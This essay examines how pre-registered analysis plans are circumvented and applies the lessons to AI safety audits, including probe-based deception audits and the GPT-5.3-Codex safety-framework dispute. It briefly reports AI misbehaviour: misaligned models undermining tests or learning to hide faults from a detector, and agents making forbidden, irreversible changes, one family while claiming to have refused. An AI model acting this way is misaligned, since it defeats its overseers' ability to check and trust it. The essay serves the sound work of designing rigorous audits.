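# How pre-registered analysis plans are circumvented, and what that means for AI safety audits

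## What pre-registration promises and what an AI safety audit would register

Pre-registration means writing down a study's questions, methods and analysis in a dated document before anyone knows the results, to stop the results from influencing those choices. Medicine has gone furthest with it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors tells journals to consider a clinical trial only if the researchers registered it by the time the first patient enrolled. Psychologists adopted the practice more recently, after many published findings failed to replicate.

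Researchers and government bodies now propose pre-registration for tests of AI models, including safety audits, which are structured checks for dangerous abilities or unwanted aims. A developer that audits its own model wants it to pass. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, compare this incentive with that of a drug company testing its own drug. They list ways a developer can make its system look better: report only the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) on which the system did well, test it on material from its own training, or pick the most favourable metric. Fixing a plan in advance should make all of this harder. But it has not always worked in psychology or medicine, where researchers have got round their own plans, carelessly or deliberately, and an AI developer could do the same.

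### What a registry stores and what a time stamp shows

*Preregistration and Transparency*, an online textbook chapter by Lakens, quotes the psychologist Bakan, who wondered in 1966 whether researchers should record their choice of statistical test in a central registry before collecting data, or mail themselves a letter so that the postmark would prove the date. Researchers now upload a plan to a repository such as the Open Science Framework, which records the date and can keep the plan hidden until they choose to publish it. Their paper then links to the plan so that reviewers can compare the two.

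The core of a pre-registration is the analysis plan, which sets how the researchers will process, test and judge the data. In a psychology experiment, it covers how many participants to recruit, when to stop collecting data, whom to exclude, how to handle missing answers and outliers, and which statistical test to use. Any choice the plan leaves open is a "researcher degree of freedom", which someone can later settle in favour of the result they want.

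A time stamp shows only that a particular file existed on a particular day. It cannot show whether the researchers had already looked at the data, or how many other files they stamped that week. The same limits apply when the owner keeps a plan private and publishes only its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a single letter. PRML, a small open-source tool, works this way for AI tests. Its maker's funding appeal, Manifund's *PRML*, claims only that a receipt proves the developer fixed the pass mark before the test, not that the result is correct. Proving even this order depends on knowing when the test took place, and the maker concedes that PRML cannot yet tie a plan to evidence from the run itself.

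### Planned tests and exploratory ones

The main abuse that a plan guards against is p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting the one that gives the wanted answer. Bakan's letter was about a simple case of it. A statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of data at least this extreme if there is no real effect, and by convention researchers claim an effect when p falls below 0.05. When there is no real effect, a researcher who sticks to one test will therefore raise a false alarm 5% of the time. A researcher might run a two-sided test, which looks for an effect in either direction, get p = 0.08, and then decide that a one-sided test was justified all along. The switch halves p to 0.04, and the researcher reports a finding. Anyone who does this whenever p lands between 0.05 and 0.10 has a false-alarm rate of 10%, and readers can't detect the switch from the published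 paper.

HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is the practice of presenting a hypothesis formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. Lakens's example is a 2011 paper by the parapsychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that people could sense the future position of a hidden picture. Bem tested five kinds of picture. Participants did better than chance on the erotic ones (p = 0.013), and Bem based the claim on those. With five tests, the usual correction lowers the significance threshold to 0.05 / 5 = 0.01, which the result misses. If the five tests were independent and nobody could sense the future, the chance that at least one would fall below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Without a dated plan that named the erotic pictures, readers have only Bem's word that the hypothesis came before the results.

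Looking through data for patterns is a legitimate way to find a hypothesis, but the same data cannot then test it, because they had no chance of counting against it. A registered plan lets readers distinguish planned tests from exploratory ones and decide how much to trust each.

In a safety audit, by contrast, the developer usually hopes to find no problem. Lakens notes that scientists who want a null result can get one by weakening the test, for instance by collecting too little data. By analogy, p-hacking an audit would mean trying different prompts or settings until the number of warnings falls low enough to pass. HARKing would mean deciding afterwards that the audit was only ever about the one kind of deception on which the model scored well.

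### Four conditions

A pre-registered plan has to meet four conditions to be useful. It has to be specific, because a vague plan fits any result. It has to predate the results, or researchers can copy their findings into it. It has to be the only plan for that question, because someone who registers ten can point to whichever one matched the results. And the researchers have to follow it or disclose what they changed. Each of the four known ways of getting round pre-registration breaks one of these conditions, and breaking any one removes most of the plan's value.

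The last condition allows honest changes. A deviation is any difference between the registered plan and what the researchers did or reported. An amendment is a change to the plan that the researchers record and date, along with what they already knew when they made it. Some deviations improve a study. In an example from Lakens, the plan did not anticipate that participants might be too drunk to do the task, and most colleagues would want the researchers to deviate from it.

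A test can meet all four conditions and still be a bad test. One that cannot detect deception, for example, is useless however carefully the developer registers it. Lakens makes the general point that registration does not change a study's quality but lets other people judge how hard the researchers tried to prove themselves wrong.

### What a developer would register

A usable plan for a safety audit needs to state at least the model version, the methods, the test data, the number of runs, the pass threshold and the decision that follows from the result.

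The model version is hard to specify because developers save many checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training, and keep adjusting a model after its main training ends. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) sets out a template for studies that use a model over the internet. The template includes a field for the date of access, because a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name. If a developer registers before training ends, the version it will test does not exist yet, so its plan has to give a rule for picking the checkpoint, such as "the one we release".

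The methods are the full text of the prompts, the settings, and the scoring procedure. The most detailed guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from places including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It also shows that evaluators cannot write every prompt in advance, because they often need to adjust their prompts to a model before they can see what it is able to do.

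The Network's answer is to have evaluators split the test questions into three groups with no overlap. As a rule of thumb, they use two to five questions for first experiments and 70–80% for tuning the prompts, and leave 20–30% alone until the final, reported run. A developer can register the split and the tuning procedure even when it cannot register the prompts' final wording. The Network describes failing to separate tuning data from reported data as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

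The number of runs matters because a model can answer the same question differently each time, even at the setting that should remove randomness. The plan also has to state how the developer will combine the runs. If a model does something dangerous in one of ten attempts at a question, averaging the attempts gives it a 10% failure rate on that question. If any dangerous attempt counts as a failure, the model fails the whole question. Both rules are defensible, but a developer that chooses between them after seeing the answers can pick whichever gives the result it wants.

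Developers and evaluators may also leave the pass threshold unstated. The PRML appeal on Manifund examines 29 published case studies from Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing scheme that asks participants in writing to publish their pass thresholds. It reports that a reader could work out the rule for passing in three of them, and that one gave an explicit number. The person who did the count is seeking money for a tool that records thresholds, so the result deserves some caution, though the appeal says the document-by-document record is public.

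An audit would also register how the results will determine whether the developer releases the model, trains it further, or holds it back. Some developers commit to this in a safety framework, a published document in which they state which tests they will run and what each result obliges them to do. PREP-Eval is looser on this point than a safety audit needs. Carro and colleagues have evaluators set success criteria in the first of six phases, but leave the choice of next steps, including deployment, until the last phase, after the results are in. That order suits a team choosing a customer service chatbot, but a developer under pressure to launch could use it to reinterpret a bad result as tolerable.

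### Who has proposed this, and how rare it is

PREP-Eval, co-written by staff of the European Commission's AI Office, is the most detailed proposal. Evaluators settle the goals, design and project plan in the first three phases, then submit the plan to a time-stamped repository, publicly or privately, before collecting and analysing data. They finish with a report that explains every deviation. Evaluators are expected to go back and revise, and the paper describes the early stages as "not carved in stone, but pre-registered".

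Others had recommended pre-registration earlier in less detail. According to Carro and colleagues, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (general-purpose AI; 2025) calls it a gold standard. They also mention a similar proposal for chemical and biological tests. Hofman and colleagues, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, want to adapt it to machine learning more broadly, partly because researchers unintentionally reuse test data.

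In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests of language models. The PRML appeal says that the draft explicitly compares documenting criteria in advance to scientific pre-registration. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The International Network builds on the NIST draft, and its glossary calls pre-registration best practice for AI evaluations. It defines pre-registration as documenting, reviewing and approving the experiments, along with draft reports of results, before setting up the model for testing. The definition does not require a public registry or a time stamp, so an organisation could meet it without any outsider seeing the plan. The guidance also leaves out tests of how a model is inclined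 to behave, a category that would include most audits for deception.

Few if any AI evaluations appear to be pre-registered, as far as anyone has measured. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a system that gathers public AI test results into standard records, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The records have a field for a link to a pre-registration. None of the benchmarks had that field filled, while the field for the score was always filled.

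That zero is weaker evidence than it looks. It concerns benchmarks, so a developer's internal audit would not show up in it. The field belongs to the system's own format and probably stays empty unless somebody supplies a link. Reuel and colleagues also deliberately left commitments made before a run to separate registration systems, and they plan to connect their records to PREP-Eval once such systems are running. Another of their figures may be better evidence about developers. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, while the outsiders' entries gave 16.6% of them. Companies that leave these settings out of their published results have some way to go before they publish them in advance.

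Carro and colleagues name only one organisation that pre-registers its AI evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body. Their review of earlier work identifies no developer that has publicly pre-registered an audit of its own model, though some may have done so. Private plans certainly exist, since one assurance firm told PRML's maker that its assessment plan already fixes the criteria before testing. But outsiders cannot check an audit against a plan they cannot see. Claims about how a developer might get round a registered audit therefore rest mostly on analogy with psychology and medicine.

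### An example audit

In a hypothetical case, a developer is training a new model and wants to know whether it deceives its users. As the model processes text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. The developer builds a linear probe, a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products, and flags the text as deceptive if the total exceeds a cutoff. The developer sets the weights by training the probe on examples of honest and deceptive answers.

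Before the model's training ends, the developer registers a plan to run the probe on the final model over 1,000 prompts. The result will count as clean if the probe flags fewer than ten of them (under 1%).

The plan has a date, a method, a sample size and a numerical pass mark. It does not specify the source of the prompts, the model layer the probe will read, the cutoff for a flag, the number of runs, or what the developer will do if the count is ten.

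## How a loose plan changes what a clean audit result proves

The developer in that example could follow the registered plan exactly and still choose the probe's layer, its cutoff and the prompts after seeing some results. A short calculation shows how much those open choices weaken a clean result as evidence. Psychologists worked out something similar for their field in 2011, but for researchers who wanted to find an effect.

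### Four small choices in psychology

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect, starting with two groups of 20 people. They analysed the random data in several ways, as a flexible researcher might, and counted how often at least one analysis gave p < 0.05. A single fixed analysis would do so 5% of the time.

Each choice alone raised the false-positive rate modestly. Picking between two related outcome measures, or their average, raised it to 9.5%. Adding ten people per group when the first test failed raised it to 7.7%. Deciding afterwards whether to control for gender raised it to 11.7%, and running three versions of the treatment but reporting whichever comparison was significant raised it to 12.6%. A researcher who did all four found a nonexistent effect in 60.7% of the 15,000 simulated samples. A stricter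 threshold of p < 0.01 only lowered this to 21.5%.

Simmons and colleagues also produced a false positive with real students. According to their birth dates, students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than those who had heard a control song (p = 0.04). To get this result, the researchers left out a third song, checked the data after roughly every ten participants, and chose father's age as a control from a long list of measures. Without that control, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33).

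The 60.7% figure applies to someone who uses all four options. In the simulations in *Accumulating evidence across studies*, mild p-hacking affected a single study much less than extreme p-hacking did. But researchers also have many more than four choices. In *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020) got false-positive rates of up to 17% just by combining different ways of cleaning reaction-time data, a step many researchers don't consider part of the analysis.

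### When the wanted result is "nothing found"

A false positive in a safety audit wastes the developer's time and may delay a launch. A miss, which is a clean result for a model that does have the problem being tested for, is more dangerous because developers can use clean results to argue that a model is safe. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an "inability safety case", an argument that a model is safe because evaluations found it unable to cause a particular harm.

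Sloppy work tends to hide real effects behind noise and small samples, which hurts a psychologist looking for an effect but helps a developer that hopes to find nothing. The developer may choose a weak test, stop after a few runs, or put little effort into elicitation (drawing out what a model can do). A misaligned model could make this worse, since it would probably have its own reasons to undermine the test.

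Drug regulators know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an existing one by more than a set margin. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) notes that researchers have strong reasons to run a careful trial when they are trying to show a difference, but may have "a much weaker stimulus" when they are trying to show none. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) explains that when a trial cannot detect differences, two treatments look more alike than they are, which raises the chance of wrongly declaring the new one good enough. The same defect does not raise the chance of a false success in a trial meant to show that one treatment is better.

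There is some evidence that wanting a null result also affects what scientists publish. In *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019) looked at 250 behavioural ecology articles in which researchers had randomly split animals into groups and then checked that the groups were similar, for instance in body size. By chance, about 5% of the articles should have reported a significant difference, but only four (1.6%) did. Chuard and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that researchers left out checks that found a significant difference, but they could not rule out "reverse P-hacking", in which researchers adjust the data or analysis until a significant difference goes away.

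Non-inferiority trials do have one protection that a simple audit lacks. Researchers must show that the plausible range for the difference excludes the margin, and a small or noisy trial tends to fail because it gives a wide range. An audit that passes whenever it finds no harmful outputs is instead easier to pass with fewer prompts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that a model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand would get through 2,100 independent prompts without a failure 12% of the time, and through 250 prompts 78% of the time.

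A developer could solve this problem by defining the pass rule in the plan as a confidence bound. For example, to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the developer would need at least 299 independent prompts with no failures. Under that rule, using fewer prompts makes the audit harder to pass.

### What one clean result is worth

Suppose a faulty model has a 20% chance of passing an audit and a sound one has a 90% chance, and that before the audit there is a 10% chance the model is faulty. These numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real developer.

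Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are faulty and 900 are sound. The audit passes 20 of the faulty ones and 810 of the sound ones. So 20 of the 830 models that pass are faulty, and a clean result lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 10% to about 2.4%.

This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to generalise with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A clean result multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a clean result from a faulty model divided by the probability of one from a sound model. Here the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. A ratio of 1 would leave the odds unchanged.

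How much a clean result proves depends on how often dangerous models and acceptable models would each produce one. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a red team (people trying to provoke harmful behaviour) succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. If the team still succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of acceptable ones, a failure lowers the odds by only a third.

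An auditor can estimate the 0.2 only with a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The other probability is harder to estimate because it requires models the auditor already knows are acceptable.

### Several plans and one clean report

Now suppose the developer has five plans for the same question and may report any clean result. This is called overissuing when researchers register the plans as separate studies. If the five results are independent for any given model, a faulty model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.33, so it passes at least one with probability 0.67. A sound model almost certainly passes at least one.

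Of the same 1,000 models, about 67 faulty ones and practically all 900 sound ones can now show a clean result. A clean result therefore lowers the risk that a model is faulty only from 10% to about 7%. A reader who believes there was one plan will estimate that risk at 2.4%.

For any number of plans k, if a faulty model passes each plan with probability a and a sound one with probability b, the rule is:

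odds after = odds before × [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ] / [1 − (1 − b)ᵏ]

As k grows, both brackets approach 1, so the information in a clean report approaches zero. The table applies the formula to the same illustrative pass rates for a reader who starts at 10% and a more worried one who starts at 50%.

| Independent plans | Faulty model passes at least one | Sound model passes at least one | Risk after a clean report, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
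|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | 2.4% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | 3.9% | 27% |
| 5 | 67% | over 99.9% | 7.0% | 40% |
| 10 | 89% | over 99.9% | 9.0% | 47% |
| 20 | 99% | over 99.9% | 9.9% | 50% |

A clean result proves less when the developer retests the same model, but not when it scraps a model that fails and trains a new one. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* shows this with invented numbers. In its example, only 10% of the developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developer intended. The test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer scraps each model that fails and stops at the first one that passes, that model has a 50% chance of being aligned, no matter how many failed before it, because each model took the test only once.

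According to the post, if the developer instead trains a model to pass the test, the chance would probably stay near 10%, because the model may only learn to hide the fault. A commenter objects that the training ideas probably succeed or fail together. If so, a long run of scrapped models is a reason to distrust the one that passed.

### Plans that overlap

Real plans for the same model are rarely independent. Two plans that use the same probe on similar prompts will mostly agree, so the second adds little to a faulty model's chance of passing. Simmons and colleagues describe the same pattern in psychology, where choosing between two outcome measures inflates false positives less when the measures are closely correlated, and perfectly correlated measures are in effect one measure.

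Suppose, for illustration, that all five plans give the same verdict half the time and behave independently the other half. A faulty model then passes at least one with probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 0.44. The 10% risk falls to 4.9%, roughly midway between the results for one plan and for five independent plans.

However, a clean result proves less when the prompts within an audit overlap. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to these similarly. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 between them, a set of prompts provides about 29% of the information its size suggests. A 520-prompt audit would then be worth about 150 independent prompts, and a faulty model would be more likely to pass.

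### What a reader gains from knowing the number of plans

A reader who learns that there were five plans can use the right row of the table. Asking for the other four results is better, because the developer could publish the same clean report whether those plans passed or failed. With the same illustrative pass rates and independent plans, five clean results would lower the risk to below 1 in 10,000. One clean result and four failures would raise it to 99%, because a sound model would almost never fail four times.

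On one Bayesian view, plans shouldn't count at all, because evidence counts only through the likelihood ratio. It therefore makes no difference whether a researcher chose a hypothesis before or after seeing the data. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) quotes the philosopher Rosenkrantz to this effect and describes a tension between Bayesian methods of this kind and calls for pre-registration.

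The tension mostly disappears once we specify what the reader has seen. A reader who sees all five results can calculate from those and ignore which one the developer chose to publicise. If the developer shows only its chosen result, the reader learns that at least one of the plans came out clean, and the probability of that depends on how many plans there were.

A reader who knows how many plans the developer chose from can even be better off than if there had been only one. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) models an evaluator who sees only the best of several measurements, knows how many there were, and raises the pass mark to compensate. Suppose each audit plan gives a safety score with normally distributed (bell-curve) errors. If the developer reports the best of five independent scores, the reader can raise the pass mark until a faulty model passes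 20% of the time, as it would with a single plan. A sound model then passes 99.5% of the time instead of 90%, because the best of five scores varies less than a single score. Di Tillio and colleagues found that selection hurts the evaluator when errors are exponential, which produces more extreme high scores. The reader therefore needs to know the shape of the errors as well as the number of plans, and needs to see scores, because a higher pass mark can't be applied to a result reported only as a "pass".

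People don't reliably make this kind of correction. In an experiment reported in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2024), some participants partly ignored the fact that the sender had selected the evidence they saw. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on an earlier version of Di Tillio and colleagues' model, also found that evaluators departed from the theory, and that researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

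Forcing a company to reveal every test may also discourage testing. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) models a company that tests a product's safety and a regulator that has stricter standards and can withdraw the product. If the regulator starts out willing to keep the product on sale and the two standards are far apart, having to reveal every test can lead the company to stop early, before it finds mildly bad news that would worry only the regulator. It may then miss a serious fault that would have convinced both that the product should be withdrawn. When the standards are close, the company tests just as much if it has to reveal every test, and secrecy only harms the regulator. By analogy, an AI developer that had to publish every audit might run fewer of them.

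### One vague plan can do the work of several

A single plan can give a developer five chances at a clean result if it fixes everything except the layer that the probe reads and there are five reasonable layers to choose from. If the developer reports whichever layer gives a clean result, the earlier calculation still applies, and with independent results the 10% risk falls to 7%. Each additional open choice multiplies the number of possible audits. Five layers, three sources of prompts and two ways of combining runs make 30 possible audits, although many would overlap.

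The developer doesn't have to run all 30 or intend to cheat. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, point out that researchers can have this problem even with only one analysis, if they would have analysed different data differently. A developer might look at the first few flagged prompts, decide in good faith that a certain layer is too noisy, and switch to another, when it would have kept the first layer if that layer had looked clean. A faulty model therefore gets a second chance to pass, even if the developer computes only one final result.

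Leaving the probe's cutoff open is worse than leaving the layer open, because the developer in the example audit can always raise the cutoff until fewer than ten prompts exceed it, whatever the model is like. If the developer is willing to raise it that far, faulty and sound models both pass every time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the risk stays at 10%.

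## Plans too vague to bind

Researchers can leave a choice open without noticing, because a sentence that looks like a decision may allow several options. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, set three requirements for avoiding this. A plan should be specific, covering every stage of the study in detail; precise, with only one interpretation of each part; and exhaustive, expressly ruling out anything not in the plan.

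An example of a vague plan is "we will use the Rosenberg self-esteem scale", which is a standard questionnaire with ten items. A researcher who has registered only that sentence can still drop items after seeing the answers, or combine them in whichever way gives the strongest effect. Dropping up to two items allows 56 different scores, although most would be closely correlated. To make the plan binding, the researcher would have to register how participants fill in the questionnaire, how to score and combine the items, what to do about missing or impossible answers, and that no other procedure will be used to measure self-esteem.

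### How much real plans leave open

Bakker and colleagues compared research plans written on two Open Science Framework forms. The unstructured form gave almost no guidance. The structured form had 26 questions with detailed instructions and came from a competition with 1,000 prizes of $1,000. Staff checked that entrants had answered every question but did not judge the quality of the research.

The team drew 53 plans of each kind at random, then dropped one structured plan that its authors had withdrawn. They scored each plan from 0 to 3 on each of 29 researcher degrees of freedom. For outliers, a plan scored 0 if it did not mention them and 1 if it described the procedure too loosely for someone else to repeat. It scored 2 if it defined an outlier objectively and gave the exact treatment, and 3 if it also ruled out any other treatment.

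The median score was 0.57 for plans written on the unstructured form and 0.81 for plans written on the structured one. The best plan in the sample scored 1.47. A randomly chosen structured plan would outscore a randomly chosen unstructured one about three times in four, so the form made a clear difference, but both groups scored near the bottom of the scale.

The table shows how many plans scored 0, meaning that they did not restrict the choice at all.

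| Choice | Unstructured plans scoring 0 | Structured plans scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a positive result (such as the p-value threshold) | 85% | 2% |
| Which statistical model to use | 38% | 2% |
| How to handle missing data | 81% | 29% |
| When to stop collecting data | 57% | 35% |
| How to handle outliers | 85% | 58% |
| How to correct or discard data during collection | 96% | 96% |
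| Whether to switch to another primary outcome | 100% | 100% |

The structured form helped most where it included a direct question, though many answers were still partial. For instance, almost all the structured plans addressed the statistical model, but only a third specified it completely. The form also let researchers promise a sample of "at least" a certain size, which leaves them free to test the data early and continue collecting if they don't like the result.

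Two people coded each plan, starting with a count of its hypotheses. Their counts matched for only 14% of plans, although they agreed on 75% of the individual scores. If trained readers cannot agree on how many predictions a plan contains, its author can later decide which ones counted.

These scores measure how much flexibility a plan leaves, not whether anyone used it. The researchers also chose their own forms, so those who wanted to stay flexible may have picked the unstructured one, which would exaggerate the benefit of the longer form.

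### Whether silence counts as a promise

The last row of the table shows that none of the 105 plans ruled out a switch of primary outcome, but a plan could score above 0 on that choice only if it explicitly said the researchers would not switch. A researcher who registers one primary outcome might reasonably think that this already excludes the others. Bakker and colleagues accept that their strict scoring partly explains the low scores, and that one could see pre-registration as ruling out deviations by definition.

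They reply that readers cannot know what an omission means. If a plan doesn't mention outliers, the researchers might intend to keep every data point, or to decide later. They also point to clinical trials, where outcome switching is common even though researchers register their outcomes. They suggest adding checkboxes to the forms for researchers to confirm that they don't intend to deviate and will report any deviation they can't avoid.

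The objection is fair for primary outcomes, since naming one normally excludes the rest. It is much weaker for outliers and missing data, because a plan that omits them names no method that could exclude others. Even full marks on the few choices where only an explicit exclusion counted would add roughly half a point to each median, and the typical plan would still score well below 2, the score for being specific and precise.

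### Longer forms and peer review

In *Preregistration specificity and adherence*, Heirene and colleagues scored 53 plans for gambling studies and found that these too restricted most choices poorly, although they restricted some better than Bakker's structured plans did.

Spitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Restriction of Researcher Degrees of Freedom Through the Psychological Research Preregistration-Quantitative Template*, used both teams' scoring schemes to test a more extensive form designed for psychology. The 103 plans written on this form restricted choices more than 52 written on the Open Science Framework's structured form. Peer review seemed to help too, since the 29 plans that had gone through it were more restrictive than the other 74. Researchers were not randomly assigned in either comparison, so those who pick a long form or submit to review may be more careful to begin with.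 Researchers can also still deviate from a tighter plan. Of the 19 published articles that Spitzer and colleagues could compare with the original plans, 14 contained undeclared deviations.

### A plan to "probe the model for deception"

Suppose a developer registers only the sentence "We will probe the model for deception." This plan is about as detailed as the self-esteem example. It names a method and a target but leaves everything else open, so it would score 0 on Bakker's scale for nearly every choice.

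The version below would bind the developer. The numbers are illustrative.

| Open choice | Wording that closes it |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | We will audit the version we release. If we change its weights afterwards, we will repeat the audit. |
| Layer | We will read layer 40 only, at the last word of each answer. |
| Training data for the probe | We will train one linear probe on all 4,000 labelled answers in file A, using the registered code. |
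| Threshold for a flag | We will set the cutoff at the score that exactly 10 of the 100,000 honest answers in file B exceed, before running any audit prompt. |
| Prompts | We will use all 1,000 prompts in file C, unedited. |
| Number of runs | We will collect ten answers to each prompt. If any of the ten exceeds the cutoff, we will count the prompt as flagged. |
| Missing answers | We will retry a failed run once. If it fails again, we will count the prompt as flagged. |
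| Check on the probe | We will run the probe on a copy of the model that we have trained to deceive. If it flags fewer than 80% of that copy's deceptive answers, the audit is inconclusive. |
| Result | The audit is clean if the probe passes this check and flags four prompts or fewer. |
| Decision | We will not release the model without a clean result. |
| Everything else | We will use no other layer, probe, cutoff or prompt set to decide the result, and will label any further analysis as exploratory. |

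The developer would register the hashes of the three files and the code along with the plan.

The plan gives a rule for setting the cutoff because the developer cannot know the number until it has trained the probe on the released model. A rule is as binding as a number if it can produce only one result.

The cutoff, the number of runs and the pass mark also have to fit together. If the cutoff flags one honest answer in 10,000, and the model answers each of 1,000 prompts ten times, an honest model should have about one prompt flagged by chance. It would almost always pass if the pass mark is four flagged prompts or fewer. With independent prompts, that pass mark also gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 1%. If a developer had registered a looser cutoff that flags one honest answer in 100, almost 10% of prompts would be flagged even for an honest model, and the developer would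 have to fail the model or abandon the plan.

The check on the probe is a positive control, and the final row makes the plan cover every case. Without that row, a developer that got five flags at layer 40 could report a clean result at layer 41 without violating the plan.

### How much depends on the number of runs

A developer that registers "we will test the agent on this task" has not said whether it will run the test once or fifty times. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, measured how much this matters for AI agents, which are models that act on their own. Nine models worked on 20 tasks in a simulated company's systems. In one task, the agent had to wait for a review board's approval before making a change. Khurdi repeated each task at least eight times per model and compared the database before and after every run to check for damage, meaning an irreversible change that the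 agent had no authority to make.

Every model family did damage at least once, but no model damaged the same task on every run. Among the four models used to develop the test, 13 combinations of model and task produced damage, and on average 80% of the runs for each combination did none. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, did damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a developer who ran the task once would miss the damage 84% of the time, and would need 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

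The choice of evidence also mattered. One family of models made the forbidden change while claiming to have refused, so a grader who read only the transcript would have recorded a safe refusal. A plan therefore has to specify what graders will examine as well as how they will grade it.

Khurdi's own pre-registration shows how a tight plan can constrain a researcher. Before testing three more models, Khurdi fixed the conditions for confirming each claim. The claim about single runs needed at least eight damaging combinations. The new models produced only five, with an average miss rate of 57.5%, so Khurdi reports the result as underpowered, not as confirmation. With a vaguer plan ("we will check whether the result holds in other models"), Khurdi could easily have presented 57.5% as a successful replication.

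The plan also counted damage as random rather than consistent only if the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate lay entirely between 5% and 95%. In a task with 16 runs, this meant between 4 and 12 damaging runs. One new model did damage in 4 of 32 runs, which did not meet the criterion, so Khurdi did not count it. The claim needed support from two new models and got exactly two. Khurdi had initially favoured one finding but demoted it under another rule.

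### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented AI case of a vague plan involves a safety framework. A developer that publishes one makes the same kind of promise as researchers who pre-register an analysis plan, though a framework is not a plan for analyzing a single study.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets "High" and "Critical" thresholds for several dangerous abilities, and a table lists the risks and required safeguards for each threshold. For a model that reaches High in cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", meaning wide use inside OpenAI. That column sets no other condition. The risk column, however, describes what such a model might do "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. A separate table, for abilities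 OpenAI is still researching, lists a misalignment report as a "potential response" when a model has long-range autonomy and is also High or Critical in some category.

A reader could conclude either that a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to trigger the safeguards or that the model must also have long-range autonomy.

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy.

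The difference mattered because OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report the framework describes. If a High rating was enough, OpenAI had not done what it promised.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of this. It argued that the company had also broken SB 53, a new California law that makes large developers follow their published frameworks. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the wording, which it again called ambiguous, and said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A spokesperson said that substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts had shown no long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents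 did not look ambiguous.

OpenAI's claim of ambiguity has independent support. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the 2025 version, said the misalignment safeguards might apply only to models with long-range autonomy, but added "it's not clear". The review is harshly critical of OpenAI, so its author had no obvious reason to read the text generously. Still, the column that lists OpenAI's obligations contains no such condition, which makes the Midas Project's reading more natural.

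OpenAI was open about the problem and published its interpretation, but it did so in the same document that announced the High rating, after it knew which reading would let it release the model without further safeguards. In a scientific study, this would be amending the analysis plan after seeing the results.

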